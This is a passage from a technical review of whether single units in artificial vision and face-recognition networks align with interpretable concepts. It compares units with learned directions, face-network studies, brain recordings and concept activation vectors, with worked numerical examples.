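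Khosla and Williams used the score to repeat the rotation experiment with pairs of trained networks. They gradually rotated one network of each pair and recalculated its match with the other. The score was highest in the original unit basis and fell steadily as the rotation increased. This happened in both early and late layers, for copies of the same network with different random starting weights, for two different designs (ResNet20 and VGG16), and for networks trained on different collections of small photographs.

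The way a layer divides its activations between units is therefore partly reproducible. This finding covers more than the count of labelled concepts, because it includes units that nobody can name. It is also weaker evidence that units are meaningful, because two networks could learn the same unit that responds to both cats and cars. Khosla and Williams say that most hidden units have no apparent meaning, even though the network's performance depends on them.

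### Axes shared with the brain

Khosla and Williams also compared networks with fMRI recordings from four people, each of whom had seen the same 1,000 photographs three times. The recordings covered the ventral visual stream, which supports object recognition, and the dorsal and lateral streams, which researchers associate more with action and social perception. The soft-matching score clearly separated the streams and the types of network, whereas weighted sums of network units, fitted to predict each voxel, did not. Networks trained to recognise objects matched the ventral stream best, and convolutional networks matched it better than transformers did.

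Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, ask whether the tuning of neurons is arbitrary or whether brains and networks favour certain axes. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, cite this work as showing that brains and networks can share axes, so that units and voxels have systematically similar tuning. That is a stronger finding than the usual one, that some weighted sum of units predicts the brain's response. But because a voxel averages over many cells, a match between a unit and a voxel doesn't establish that any one of those cells is tuned like the unit.

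### Why training might favour the units

The brain's favoured axes include selective responses to faces, places and food, and artificial networks also contain units selective for such classes. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that this makes it harder to attribute the brain's axes to how much these things matter to people, since artificial networks have no information about their importance. A more general explanation has to identify something in the network that treats the unit axes differently from other directions.

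The activation function is the most obvious candidate for what makes unit axes special, because a layer usually applies it to each unit separately. Bird (2025) tested this in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* by changing the axes along which the function acts. In one network, a layer had 24 units but its activation function acted along 48 directions, most of which did not match the unit axes. Activations should gather around these new directions if the activation function is responsible, but should still gather around the unit axes if units are special in themselves.

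To find out, Bird measured how many activation vectors lay inside a narrow cone,

f(θ) = share of activation vectors d with cos(angle between d and b(θ)) ≥ ε,

where b(θ) is the centre of the cone and ε sets its width. With ε = 0.9, the cone includes everything within about 26° of its centre. Bird turned the cone through a full circle in the plane of each pair of favoured directions. After training, the share rose whenever the cone pointed along one of those directions (or, in some networks, away from it) and fell in between. Before training it did not, and the trained activations showed no tendency to gather around the units.

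Bird changed the favoured directions and the activations followed, which is causal evidence. Bird also left out any activation function immediately before the measured layer, so the pattern couldn't have come simply from such a function squeezing its outputs into a particular shape. But the networks were small autoencoders trained to reproduce simple images, and the activations gathered around only some of the favoured directions. A cluster near an axis also may not correspond to a concept.

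*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) argues that two constraints on brains can also favour the unit axes: firing rates can't be negative, and firing uses energy. ReLU networks share the first constraint, and penalties on large weights or activations resemble the second.

A small example shows how the two work together. Suppose two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each vary evenly between −1 and 1. A unit that carries only z₁ must add a constant of 1 to avoid negative values. If energy is the average squared activation, the unit uses 1/3 + 1 = 1.33, and a pair of such units uses 2.67. If the units instead carry (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, each combination can fall to −1.41, so each unit needs a constant of 1.41 and uses 1/3 + 2 = 2.33, for a total of 4.67. Mixing the factors therefore uses 75% more energy to carry the same information.

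The advantage depends on which combinations of factors occur. In the example, the pairs (z₁, z₂) fill a square, whose corners make mixing inefficient. If they filled a disc, every direction would extend equally far and no basis would be more efficient than another. If the two factors were never extreme at the same time, so that the pairs filled a diamond with its corners on the axes, mixing would be more efficient than separating them. Whittington and Dorrell likewise say that units separate factors only if the distribution of inputs is square enough. They draw most of their examples from navigation and memory, and say that vision needs much more work because its underlying task is less clear.

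Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, can also weaken alignment. Zhou and colleagues found that it considerably reduced the number of concepts that units matched in AlexNet. They suggest that batch normalisation lets a layer rotate its axes more easily as it learns.

### When two networks must share axes

The explanations so far cover why a network would prefer the unit axes, but not which concepts should go on which units. Yamins and Nayebi prove that under certain conditions two networks must use the same axes. Their proof starts from two kinds of agreement between layers. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one's activations into the other's without losing information, and strongly aligned if each unit in one is a rescaled copy of a unit in the other.

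Weak alignment at a single layer doesn't imply strong alignment, as the toy layer shows. But the theorem requires weak alignment at two adjacent layers, with a ReLU between them. ReLU bends each unit's response at zero, so a plot of the next layer's input against this layer's weighted sums has a crease wherever a unit's sum crosses zero. A linear map can stretch or tilt the plot but can't move a crease or smooth it out. If the second network's units were mixtures of the first network's, their creases would lie along different lines, and no linear map could match the two networks at the next layer. So if the networks match before and after the ReLU, their unit axes must match too. For softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, the argument uses the curvature of the response instead of a crease.

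It applies only to axes that the network uses. With ReLU, this means that the unit is on for some inputs and off for others, and that the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. Let d be the number of units in the first network's layer, and let m be the smallest number of used axes with which any network of the same general design could solve the task to the required accuracy. Then

share of the first network's axes that match ≥ m/d.

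If a layer has 512 units and the task requires at least 384 used axes, at least three-quarters of the axes match, but the theorem guarantees only a quarter if the layer is four times as wide as it needs to be. The guarantee is therefore stronger for harder tasks and smaller networks. Yamins and Nayebi also prove versions for approximate matches. A second group of theorems shows that a linear match at the last layer alone implies a match at the earlier ones.

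The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Practical vision networks are rarely minimal, and there is no obvious way to work out m for a task like recognising objects in photographs. The theorem concerns agreement between two networks, so even a perfect match would not show that the shared axes mean anything to people. It fits well with the partial agreement that Khosla and Williams measured, but it doesn't predict how much agreement there should be.

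### Better directions than the units

Units can be easier to interpret than random directions but harder to interpret than directions chosen to fit the data. David Klindt and colleagues looked for such directions in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They scored each direction by the average similarity of the five images that activated it most, using an existing network trained to measure how similar two pictures look. The scores agreed moderately well with human judgments in the early layers of ResNet-50 but less well in later ones, so the main analysis covers an early layer with 256 units in a network trained on small photographs.

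The candidate directions came from K-means clustering, which divides the activation vectors into K groups of similar vectors and represents each group by its centre. The directions of these centres scored higher than both the units and the directions from principal component analysis, a sparse autoencoder and other methods. Using 128, 256 or 512 groups made little difference.

Klindt and colleagues also added units in pairs. Most sums scored lower than the better of the two units, as expected if units are somewhat special, but a sizable fraction scored higher. Adding a second unit improved the score least for units that already had consistent top images. A mixture of well-aligned and poorly aligned units would produce this pattern.

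However, clustering has a built-in advantage. The images that activate a unit most need to share only that one high activation, whereas images in a cluster have similar activations across the whole layer, so they are likely to look alike. Klindt and colleagues found a gap between units and clusters even in untrained networks, so part of the advantage must come from the images and the network's design rather than from anything the network has learned.

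Klindt and colleagues applied the same method to the 159 face cells in which Higgins and colleagues had found single cells that matched disentangled variables. The clustered directions had more consistent top images than the cells did, and also matched the disentangled variables better. Combining cells averages out noise, which could explain some of this improvement. Either way, the result is compatible with that of Higgins and colleagues, who showed that real cells match better than random mixtures of cells, because the clustered directions are selected mixtures.

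*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared units with learned directions in three online experiments, in which 481 participants gave 16,835 responses. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activated a unit or a direction, nine contrasting images, and two new images. Participants chose the new image that belonged with the first nine, which is easy if those nine have an obvious property in common.

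The experiments covered 80 units from ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG16, spread over many layers. For each unit, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to describe the layer's activations as sums of ten directions:

A ≈ ZDᵀ, with no negative numbers in Z or D.

Each row of A is an activation vector, each column of D is a direction, and Z gives the amount of each direction in each activation. The researchers then tested the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images. They also controlled for a flaw in the usual procedure, which lets participants find the answer from the general subject of the pictures. If all nine images show dogs, for example, a participant can pick the new picture with a dog in it without knowing what the unit responds to.

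In all the experiments, people recognised the shared pattern more reliably for the learned directions than for the units, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. This fits the idea that later layers represent more concepts than they have units, so concepts have to share units (superposition).

To measure how far the learned directions were from the units, Colin and colleagues used a score for each direction d in a layer of p units:

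H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1).

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A single unit scores 1, and a direction with equal weight on every unit scores 0. In a layer of 256 units, a direction with equal weights on four units scores 0.93, and one with equal weights on 64 units scores 0.53. The identity direction in the toy layer, (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.03.

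The learned directions were spread over more units in ResNet-50 than in VGG16, so ResNet-50 seemed easier to interpret only when people judged the learned directions. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar pattern with labels. Of the designs they tested, ResNet had the largest number of distinct labelled concepts, but VGG had the most per unit. Batch normalisation may contribute to the difference, since ResNet-50 uses it and the standard VGG16 does not.

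The human experiments are better evidence than the automatic scores, but they also somewhat favour the learned directions. Colin and colleagues ranked only 2,900 images for each direction, 2,500 of them from the top 5% for the original unit. Images that activate the direction but not the unit would mostly be missing, so the direction could look more coherent than it would across the full collection. Like most tests of labels, the task also covers only strongly activating images.

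Neither method suits an axis with two opposite ends. The viewpoint direction in the toy layer, (0.8, −0.6), has a negative weight, so non-negative factorisation cannot return it. Cluster centres computed after ReLU cannot match it either, because the average of non-negative activations is never negative. At best, both methods would split the axis into two separate directions, as a pair of rectified units does. The experiments therefore show that there are better directions than the units, but not that these methods find every kind of concept.

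### How alignment changes with scale

If units become mixed because a network has too few of them, we might expect larger networks to separate concepts into different units. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) found that some units do become more selective as networks grow, but that they make up a shrinking share of the network.

The study counts "Rosetta Neurons", units that have a counterpart in another, independently trained network. Two units are counterparts if each is the other's closest match, judged by the correlation of their activations over many images and positions. For vision, Dravid and colleagues compared image-generating networks with image-recognition networks of about the same size, from 80 million to 5 billion parameters. The number of matched units followed

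R = c xᵅ,

where x is the number of units in a network, c is a constant, and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The largest networks had about 15 times as many units as the smallest. With α = 0.6, that gives about five times as many matched units, so their share of the network falls to about a third of what it was. Untrained networks had very few matches and no such trend, so the larger pool of units does not explain the growth.

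Dravid and colleagues tested whether these units were also easier to interpret. They sampled matched and unmatched units from OpenCLIP, a family of networks trained on images and text, and used a language model to judge whether each unit's 20 top images showed a single coherent feature. As the networks grew, the share of units that passed rose among matched units and fell among unmatched ones.

The proposed explanation is that concepts compete for limited capacity. Suppose that the r-th most useful concept has importance r^(−β), with β greater than 1, and that a network's capacity for separating concepts is proportional to its number of units, x. Suppose also that separating a concept further brings diminishing benefits. The network then does best by isolating concepts up to some rank r₀ and leaving the rest mixed, and r₀ grows in proportion to x^(1/β). If β = 2, a network with four times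 as many units isolates only twice as many concepts, because it also uses capacity to separate the most useful ones more cleanly. A larger network also represents a greater number of rare concepts, which share the remaining units.

This calculation assumes that a network always represents more concepts than it has units, and Dravid and colleagues have not derived it from how training works. The language model's judgments are also uncertain, because a unit whose top 20 images are consistent can still respond to something else at lower activations. But this problem affects both matched and unmatched units, so it doesn't readily explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions.

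## Face-recognition networks: identity, gender and viewpoint

Face-recognition networks are convenient for testing whether single units reveal concepts, because large collections of photographs have labels for both a concept (whose face it is) and a transformation (how far the head has turned). Training rewards these networks only for telling people apart, so one might expect them to discard all information about viewpoint.

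Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, examined a 101-layer convolutional network trained on 5.7 million images of 58,020 people. They showed it 22,357 images of 3,531 people (22,248 images according to the later journal version) and recorded the activations of the 512 units in its penultimate layer, which together serve as the network's description of a face.

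### What each unit carries

Parde and colleagues measured identification by comparing pairs of images using only a random subset of the units. They calculated the probability that two images of one person would be more similar than two images of different people, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect identification. This probability was close to 1 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16, 0.80 with 4 and 0.72 with only 2. The choice of units made little difference. The units were nearly uncorrelated, with 95% of the correlations between pairs smaller than 0.17, so each unit added new information.

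They then calculated how much of each unit's variance an attribute explains:

r² = Σₖ nₖ(ūₖ − ū)² / Σᵢ(uᵢ − ū)²

Here uᵢ is the unit's activation for image i, ū is its average over all images, and ūₖ is its average over the nₖ images in group k. Each group is one person for identity and one of five ranges of angle for viewpoint.

| | Identity | Gender | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of a unit's variance | 69.1% | 0.45% | 0.20% |
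| Highest share in any unit | 76.1% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Share expected from random groups | 16% | under 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Units with a significant effect | all | 71.5% | 54.7% |
| Linear prediction from all 512 units | – | 91.1% correct | error of 7.35° |

Part of the 69.1% comes from the large number of people. The average of a few random numbers is rarely zero, so even meaningless groups explain some of the variance. With K random groups and N images, the expected share of variance explained is (K − 1)/(N − 1), which is about 0.159 for 3,531 people. The standard correction gives (0.691 − 0.159)/(1 − 0.159), or about 63%. It barely changes the figures for gender and viewpoint, which have only two and five groups.

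The significance test also wrongly treats images of the same person as independent. With equally many images of each person, about 6% of units would pass the test for gender even if genders were assigned to people at random. The observed rate of 71.5% is still far higher.

### Why these units are not detectors of people

A unit can help separate people without being a detector for any of them. Suppose that a unit's activations are normally distributed and that identity explains 63% of their variance. For more than half of all people, the average activation would then differ from a typical person's by less than the standard deviation across images of one person. Even the person with the highest average would not stand out, because around 50 of the 22,248 images would produce an activation above that average, and only about three of them would show that person. Parde and colleagues therefore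 call these units "identity-separator units" rather than identity-tuned ones.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, describe units in a different face network as more like detectors. They identified a subset of units as identity-selective, found that these units could also discriminate new faces, and reported from manipulating the network that the units were important for recognition. Both accounts can be right, because some people will always be at the extremes of a graded unit's range, and the unit may therefore count as selective for them. But if other networks resemble the one that Parde and colleagues studied, the units outside the selective subset also carry much information about identity.

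Each unit shares only about 0.2% of its variance with viewpoint, yet the layer as a whole represents viewpoint well. If the 512 units were completely uncorrelated, these shares would add up to about 100%, and together the units would predict viewpoint almost perfectly. The real units overlap somewhat, so the prediction is not perfect. With 32 units the shares add up to only 6%, and Parde and colleagues found that prediction was no better than chance. An investigator who labelled the units one at a time would probably miss viewpoint, and might conclude that the network had filtered it out.

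The 0.2% figure covers only the effects of head turning that are the same for everyone, so a turn could still change a unit's activation considerably for individual people. If it raised the activation for half the people and lowered it equally for the other half, the average effect would be zero and the changes would count as variation within each person. That remaining variation is about 37% of the total after the correction, and it also includes the effects of lighting, expression and age. To isolate the effect of viewpoint, researchers would need to follow each person's activations through a controlled turn.

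### Directions that separate the attributes

Parde and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the layer's principal components instead of its units. The effects of identity were largest in the first components, along which the activations vary most. The effects of gender peaked in components 2 to 10 and again in 164 to 202, and the effects of viewpoint peaked between 220 and 230. Predictions from 30 neighbouring components at a time followed the same pattern. The layer therefore separates the three attributes much more cleanly along these combinations of units than along individual units.

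They also compared the components with the directions that best predict each attribute. Identity aligned mostly with the first 150 components, gender with components 150 to 200, and viewpoint with later ones. This is weaker evidence for the ordering, because the viewpoint direction comes from linear regression, which gives large weights to components that vary little. If two components are equally correlated with viewpoint but one has a hundredth of the variance, regression gives that one ten times the weight. The effects within each component don't have this bias.

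None of the 512 units aligned with the components for a particular attribute. Each unit was spread about evenly over all the components, so identity, gender and viewpoint all contributed to its activation. Parde and colleagues conclude that the unit axes are arbitrary and that any other set of perpendicular axes would work equally well.

A difference between the layers may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that rotating a layer of AlexNet greatly reduces the number of nameable units. In this face network, training fixes the length of the activation vector and then applies a linear classifier, and neither step distinguishes the unit axes from other directions. Unless the layer also applies a nonlinear function to each unit, there is no obvious reason for training to favour those axes. The conclusion may therefore hold for the top of a face network but not for its earlier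 layers.

Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*, replicated the results in a second face network with a different design. They also explain that the main network processes every image twice, once as it is and once flipped left to right, and averages the two activation vectors. This limits what the viewpoint results mean, because a left profile and its mirror image produce exactly the same averaged vector. The network can represent how far a head has turned but not which way, so no unit in this layer could have been a detector for heads facing left.

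### Fitting the axis model to artificial units

Researchers have also fitted Chang and Tsao's axis model to artificial units. Dong, Sun and Hu (2019), in *Face representation by deep learning*, used a 50-dimensional face space like theirs, rebuilt each image from its 50 numbers, and ran it through six face-recognition networks. They then tried to predict each unit's activation with two models:

linear: u = ⟨z, a⟩ + b

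axis: u = c₀ + c₁s + c₂s² + c₃s³, where s = ⟨z, â⟩

Here z is the list of 50 features. In the linear model, regression fits the weights a freely. In the axis model, â is the average of all the faces weighted by the unit's activation, like the spike-triggered average for cells. Regression then fits only the shape of the curve.

On two collections of everyday photographs, the linear model's predictions correlated at about 0.6 with the actual activations in the four newer networks, compared with about 0.25 for the axis model's predictions. Dong and colleagues conclude that the axis model does not adequately describe these units, and that artificial networks and monkeys differ in this respect.

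However, the linear model is also a form of axis coding, because its predicted activation depends only on the position along a. The curve does not explain the difference in performance either, since adding a cubic curve to the linear model did not change the results. The remaining difference between the two models is how they estimate the axis. Dong and colleagues suggest that the linear model did better because it has more fitted parameters, but extra parameters alone would not normally improve predictions for new images.

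A likelier explanation is that the weighted average tilts towards the features that vary most, as it does for monkey cells. For a linear unit a·z whose features average zero, the weighted average is proportional to Cov(z)a. Suppose a unit computes 0.1z₁ + z₂, where the features are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1. Both features contribute equally to the unit's variance, but the estimated axis is proportional to (10, 1) and almost ignores z₂. Predictions from this axis correlate with the unit's activations at only 0.71, although the unit is perfectly linear. Principal components usually have very different variances, so this problem arises unless the experimenter rescales them.

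In *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing areas*, Raman and Hosoya (2020) generated faces whose 50 features all varied equally. They found units whose activation rose along their estimated axis and was flat at right angles to it, as in monkey cells. Units in the lower layers of the network, which respond to simple local patterns, also showed this tuning. Flat responses at right angles count against exemplar coding, but they don't establish that a unit belongs to a specialised code for identity.

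The linear model also explains only about 36% of the variance, given a correlation of 0.6. Each rebuilt image depends only on its 50 numbers, and the units have no noise, so most of the remaining variance probably reflects nonlinear responses.

### Which face patches the networks resemble

Raman and Hosoya tested whether each layer of a face network corresponds to a stage of face processing in the monkey brain. They trained AlexNet to identify 2,622 people, selected the units that responded much more to faces than to other objects, and simulated four earlier monkey experiments. They compared the results with published data from the middle patch ML and the anterior patch AM.

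| Property | Layers most like AM | Layers most like ML |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning to view and identity | top | intermediate |
| Tolerance of changes in size | top | top |
| Preference for shape or appearance | intermediate to top | lowest |
| Features of cartoon faces | no comparison | lower |
| Contrast between parts of the face | no comparison | none |

The top layer resembled AM in several ways. Its units responded more to appearance than to shape, and their axes for frontal and profile faces had an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.31 in AM and 0.08 in the lowest layer. No single layer resembled ML on every test. For example, in the contrast experiment, most ML cells respond to differences in brightness involving the eyes or nose, whereas the network's units responded mainly to the forehead, the largest region of the picture.

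The same pattern appeared in a much deeper face network and in six variants of the original design. Networks trained on general photographs or on flowers also showed it, but more weakly. Raman and Hosoya suggest that training networks to classify images neglects shape, which ML represents strongly. They caution that the monkey experiments may have sampled different groups of ML cells, or that ML may correspond to a combination of layers. The AM result is also less decisive than a mismatch would have been, because a model can pass a test of tuning and still work differently from the brain.

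### Units that treat left and right profiles alike

The anterior lateral patch (AL) lies between ML and AM. Many of its cells respond similarly to the left and right profiles of a face but differently to the front view, a pattern called mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues explain how this tuning can arise in two steps.

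In the first step, a convolutional layer becomes equivariant under reflection. Let x be an image, g a left–right flip and f(x) the layer's activation maps, which record each channel's activation at every position. The layer is equivariant if

f(gx) = g f(x),

so that flipping the image simply flips the maps. In the second step, a later layer combines the activations from all positions. If this pooling operation h ignores where each activation occurred, as a sum or an average does, then

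h(f(gx)) = h(g f(x)) = h(f(x)).

The pooled activation is therefore the same for an image and its mirror image. Because faces are roughly symmetric, a mirrored left profile looks like a right profile, so the pooled unit responds similarly to both views.

A channel with just three positions illustrates how the responses change from stage to stage:

| | Left profile | Front | Right profile |
|---|---|---|---|
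| Activations at the three positions | 6, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 6 |
| First position alone | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum over positions | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Second pooled channel | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Sum of both pooled channels | 9 | 9 | 9 |

An investigator who looked only at the first position would find a detector for left profiles. Each pooled channel distinguishes profiles from frontal views but no longer indicates which way the head has turned. Adding the two channels removes the effect of viewpoint, although the earlier activations still contain it. If their sum differs between people, the final unit has an axis for identity that does not change with viewpoint.

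Equivariance in this sense requires the same channel to respond to a feature and its mirror image. A network could instead use one channel for noses pointing left and another for noses pointing right, just as it can have separate curve detectors for different angles. Pooling over positions would not combine the two channels, so a later unit would have to add their outputs.

To look for mirror-symmetric tuning in trained networks, Farzmahdi and colleagues rendered 225 objects from nine categories, each in nine views from left profile to right profile. For every layer, they measured how much the activations differed between each pair of views, reversed the order of the views along one side of the table of differences, and correlated the reversed table with the original. A high correlation means that the layer distinguishes between views but not between mirror images. In an AlexNet trained on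 ordinary photographs, this correlation for faces was below 0.1 throughout the convolutional layers and above 0.6 from the first fully connected layer, which combines all positions. Replacing that layer with an average over positions gave nearly the same result, so the effect did not depend on the layer's learned weights.

To test where the equivariance comes from, Farzmahdi and colleagues trained four networks of the same design. The first learned ten categories of animals and vehicles and developed mirror-symmetric tuning for faces, even though its training set had no face category. The second learned to read house numbers, which are mostly asymmetric, and developed very little. For the third, the researchers flipped half of the digits but kept their labels, so that a 7 and its mirror image were both "7", and this network developed the tuning. The fourth saw the same images but had to treat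 flipped digits as separate categories, and its tuning was weak. Since the last two networks differed only in their labels, the need to ignore reflection produced the tuning.

The effect also appears in individual units. Earlier work had found units with mirror-symmetric tuning in untrained networks, but Farzmahdi and colleagues show that the criterion it used accepted many asymmetric units. Under a stricter criterion, the first fully connected layer had more than twice as many mirror-symmetric units after training as before. They also took one highly symmetric unit per object and kept only the parts of the image that contributed most to its response, which largely preserved its tuning. Shuffling those parts had little further effect on the symmetry of the tuning in a larger group of highly symmetric units. The units seem to respond to local features such as a nose or a wheel rather than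 to the arrangement of the whole object.

In comparisons with recordings from monkeys, the last convolutional layers best matched the middle patches, the first fully connected layer matched AL, and the fully connected layers matched AM. The match with the middle patches is consistent with the results of Raman and Hosoya, who also found one in intermediate layers when they tested view and identity, and found mismatches when they tested other properties.

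### Newer networks

No published study appears to have repeated Parde and colleagues' unit-by-unit analysis on current face networks or on vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Farzmahdi and colleagues tested one transformer, which lacked the mirror-symmetric tuning they found in convolutional networks. It is unknown whether identity would be as evenly spread over a transformer's units.

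Recent studies have instead examined the whole activation vector. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) found that networks that recognise people by their bodies also encode gender and viewpoint in a form that a linear model can decode. The networks that identified people best seemed to retain more of this information, so good recognition evidently doesn't require discarding it. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared face models with human judgments of similarity and found that the models differed more clearly when the two faces in a pair could have different viewpoints, which is a reason to be cautious about comparisons that use only frontal faces.

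Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, come closest to looking for a transformation axis. They used an image generator to vary one attribute of a synthetic face at a time, such as head angle, age or lighting, and followed the activation vector of three face networks. If v(e) is the direction in which the vector moves from point e, scaled to length one, their measure is the average of

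1 − ⟨v(e), v(e′)⟩

over nearby points e and e′ that belong to the same person. It is 0 if the vectors all move in the same direction and 1 if the directions are unrelated. Head angle and age had the lowest values and lighting and contrast some of the highest, so turning a head moves nearby activation vectors in relatively similar directions. Training two of the networks further on faces that varied only in head angle raised the value for head angle more than training on any other attribute did.

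The measure does not account for the length of each movement, so a low value could come from a very small but consistent change. It also compares only points from the same person, so even a value of 0 would not show whether the same direction describes a turn of someone else's head.

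## Finding concept directions without relying on units

Parde and colleagues studied a face network in which every unit mixed identity, gender and viewpoint, yet the layer as a whole held all three along identifiable directions. They could find these directions because the photographs were labeled with who was in them and how far each head was turned. Finding a direction with such labels is an ordinary statistical fit, but an investigator who lacks them has to assume something about how concepts are arranged in activation space.

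### Directions from labelled examples

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations whose weights are fitted to labels. Linear regression suits a graded property such as head angle. For a concept that is either present or absent, a linear classifier finds a flat boundary between the activation vectors of images with the concept and those of images without it.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) applied this to any concept that someone can collect pictures of. To find a direction for "striped", they recorded one layer's activations for pictures of striped things and for random pictures, then trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary. Some of their experiments used only about 30 pictures per concept. The comparison set can also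 show a second concept, such as brown hair when the first is black hair. Comparing heads facing left with heads facing right would give a direction for viewpoint.

To test whether a class depends on the concept, they calculate how the network's output for that class, h, changes as the activations φ move slightly along the vector v:

S = ∇h(φ) · v.

The score for "striped" and "zebra" is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

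Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, with different random pictures, and reject the concept unless the scores differ consistently from 0.5. They also sort new pictures by their similarity to the vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes using a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. The vector apparently reflected what the people in the training pictures wore, so the name of the training set does not always describe the direction well.

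### Making a direction invariant

A probe for identity can fail in the same way if viewpoint and identity vary together in the training pictures. Suppose they include only face A looking left, which is (2, 11) in the toy layer, and face B looking right, which is (13, 9). The classifier with the widest margin uses the direction between them, (11, −2). Its readings are 0 for A and 125 for B, with a threshold halfway, at 62.5. But A looking right gives 100 and B looking left gives 25, so the classifier gets both wrong. It fails because turning A's head from left to right changes the reading by 100, while replacing A with B at the same angle changes it by only 25.

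Using only frontal views avoids this confusion but doesn't determine a unique direction. In the toy layer, the sum of the identity and viewpoint directions, v + w, reads 10 for A and 15 for B from the front, just as v does. But v + w also reads 15 for A looking right, the same as for B from the front. A test on new frontal photographs would not reveal this problem, because the viewpoint reading is zero in all of them.

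The remedy is to train the probe on the same range of angles for every person, and to test it on people and angles it has not seen. With all six photographs, the difference between the average activations for B and A is (3, 4), which points exactly along v.

Another option is to measure the effect of the transformation and remove it. One step to the right adds d = (4, −3) to the activations, so the faulty direction u = (11, −2) can be corrected by subtracting its component along d:

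u − (⟨u, d⟩/‖d‖²) d = (11, −2) − 2 × (4, −3) = (3, 4).

Removing a single direction is enough here because a turn moves the activations for both faces by the same vector. If it moved each person's activations differently, the investigator would have to remove every direction in which turns move them, and would lose any identity information along those directions.

### Writing a concept and reading it

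In the toy layer, v and w are at right angles, so a single direction can serve two purposes: it shows how the activations change when a concept changes, and it recovers the concept's value. In general, these are different directions. Suppose that two concepts with values s and t produce the activations

φ = s(1, 0) + t(1, 1)/√2.

Raising s by 1 adds (1, 0) to the activations, so the layer writes s along (1, 0). But the projection onto (1, 0) is s + t/√2, which mixes the two concepts. Subtracting the second activation from the first removes t and leaves s, so the direction that reads s is (1, −1). It is at right angles to the direction the layer writes t along, and 45 degrees from (1, 0).

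Using the reading direction to change the concept has side effects. Adding (1, −1) to the activations raises s by 2 but also lowers t by 1.41, whereas adding (1, 0) raises s by 1 and does not change t.

A transformation axis is a writing direction, and an invariant axis is a reading direction. An invariant axis for identity must be perpendicular to the writing direction for viewpoint, but not necessarily to the writing direction for identity or the reading direction for viewpoint.

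A CAV is a reading direction because the classifier chooses the weights that best separate the two sets. This can make the sensitivity score wrong. Suppose a class output equals t and ignores s. Its gradient is (0, √2), so moving along (1, 0) has no effect, as it should. But moving along the reading direction (1, −1) changes the output by −√2, so the concept appears to count against the class in every picture. Refitting the vector 500 times wouldn't expose the error, because the result would be the same each time.

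Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose estimating the writing direction instead. If c is the concept's label, their estimate is

p = cov(φ, c)/var(c).

For yes-or-no labels, the estimated writing direction is the average activation vector with the concept minus the average without it. Testing this estimate required pictures for which the true change in activations was known. In one experiment, the researchers stamped a date on some photographs of skin lesions, then subtracted each photograph's activations without the stamp from its activations with it. Other experiments changed the brightness of hand X-rays and the parts of computer-generated birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the estimated writing direction was closer to the true change than the classifier's weights were. The classifier's weights are meant to separate pictures with the concept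 from pictures without it, and they did this better than the estimated direction.

The difference in averages still depends on the choice of pictures. In the example with s and t, it recovers (1, 0) only if the two concepts are uncorrelated. If they have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the covariance formula gives a direction about 15 degrees from (1, 0). Regression onto s would still find (1, −1) exactly, because it can use the second activation to cancel t. Pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept avoid the problem, and a controlled transformation provides such pairs automatically.

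### Learning pairs of directions without labels

When there are no labels, a unit that responds to several concepts can be a useful starting point. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) took the 100 images that most activated a unit, grouped them by their activations across the whole layer, and averaged the activations in each group. One unit in a late layer of Inception-v3 responded to apples and to sports fields, and the two averages gave a separate direction for each. Another responded to underwater scenes, which formed either one group or two (coral and scuba divers), depending on the distance threshold the researchers set. In a test with eight participants, all could pick out the image that didn't belong with a direction's top images. But the method uses only the images that most activate one unit, and the threshold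 partly determines how many concepts it finds.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, search the whole layer and learn a reading direction and a writing direction for each concept. They treat the activations at each position in an image as a separate vector φ, which describes one patch. A reading direction w and a threshold b form a detector that is on when ⟨w, φ⟩ exceeds b. Training favours clear responses and few active detectors per patch, and it penalises detectors that are on for almost no patches or for too many.

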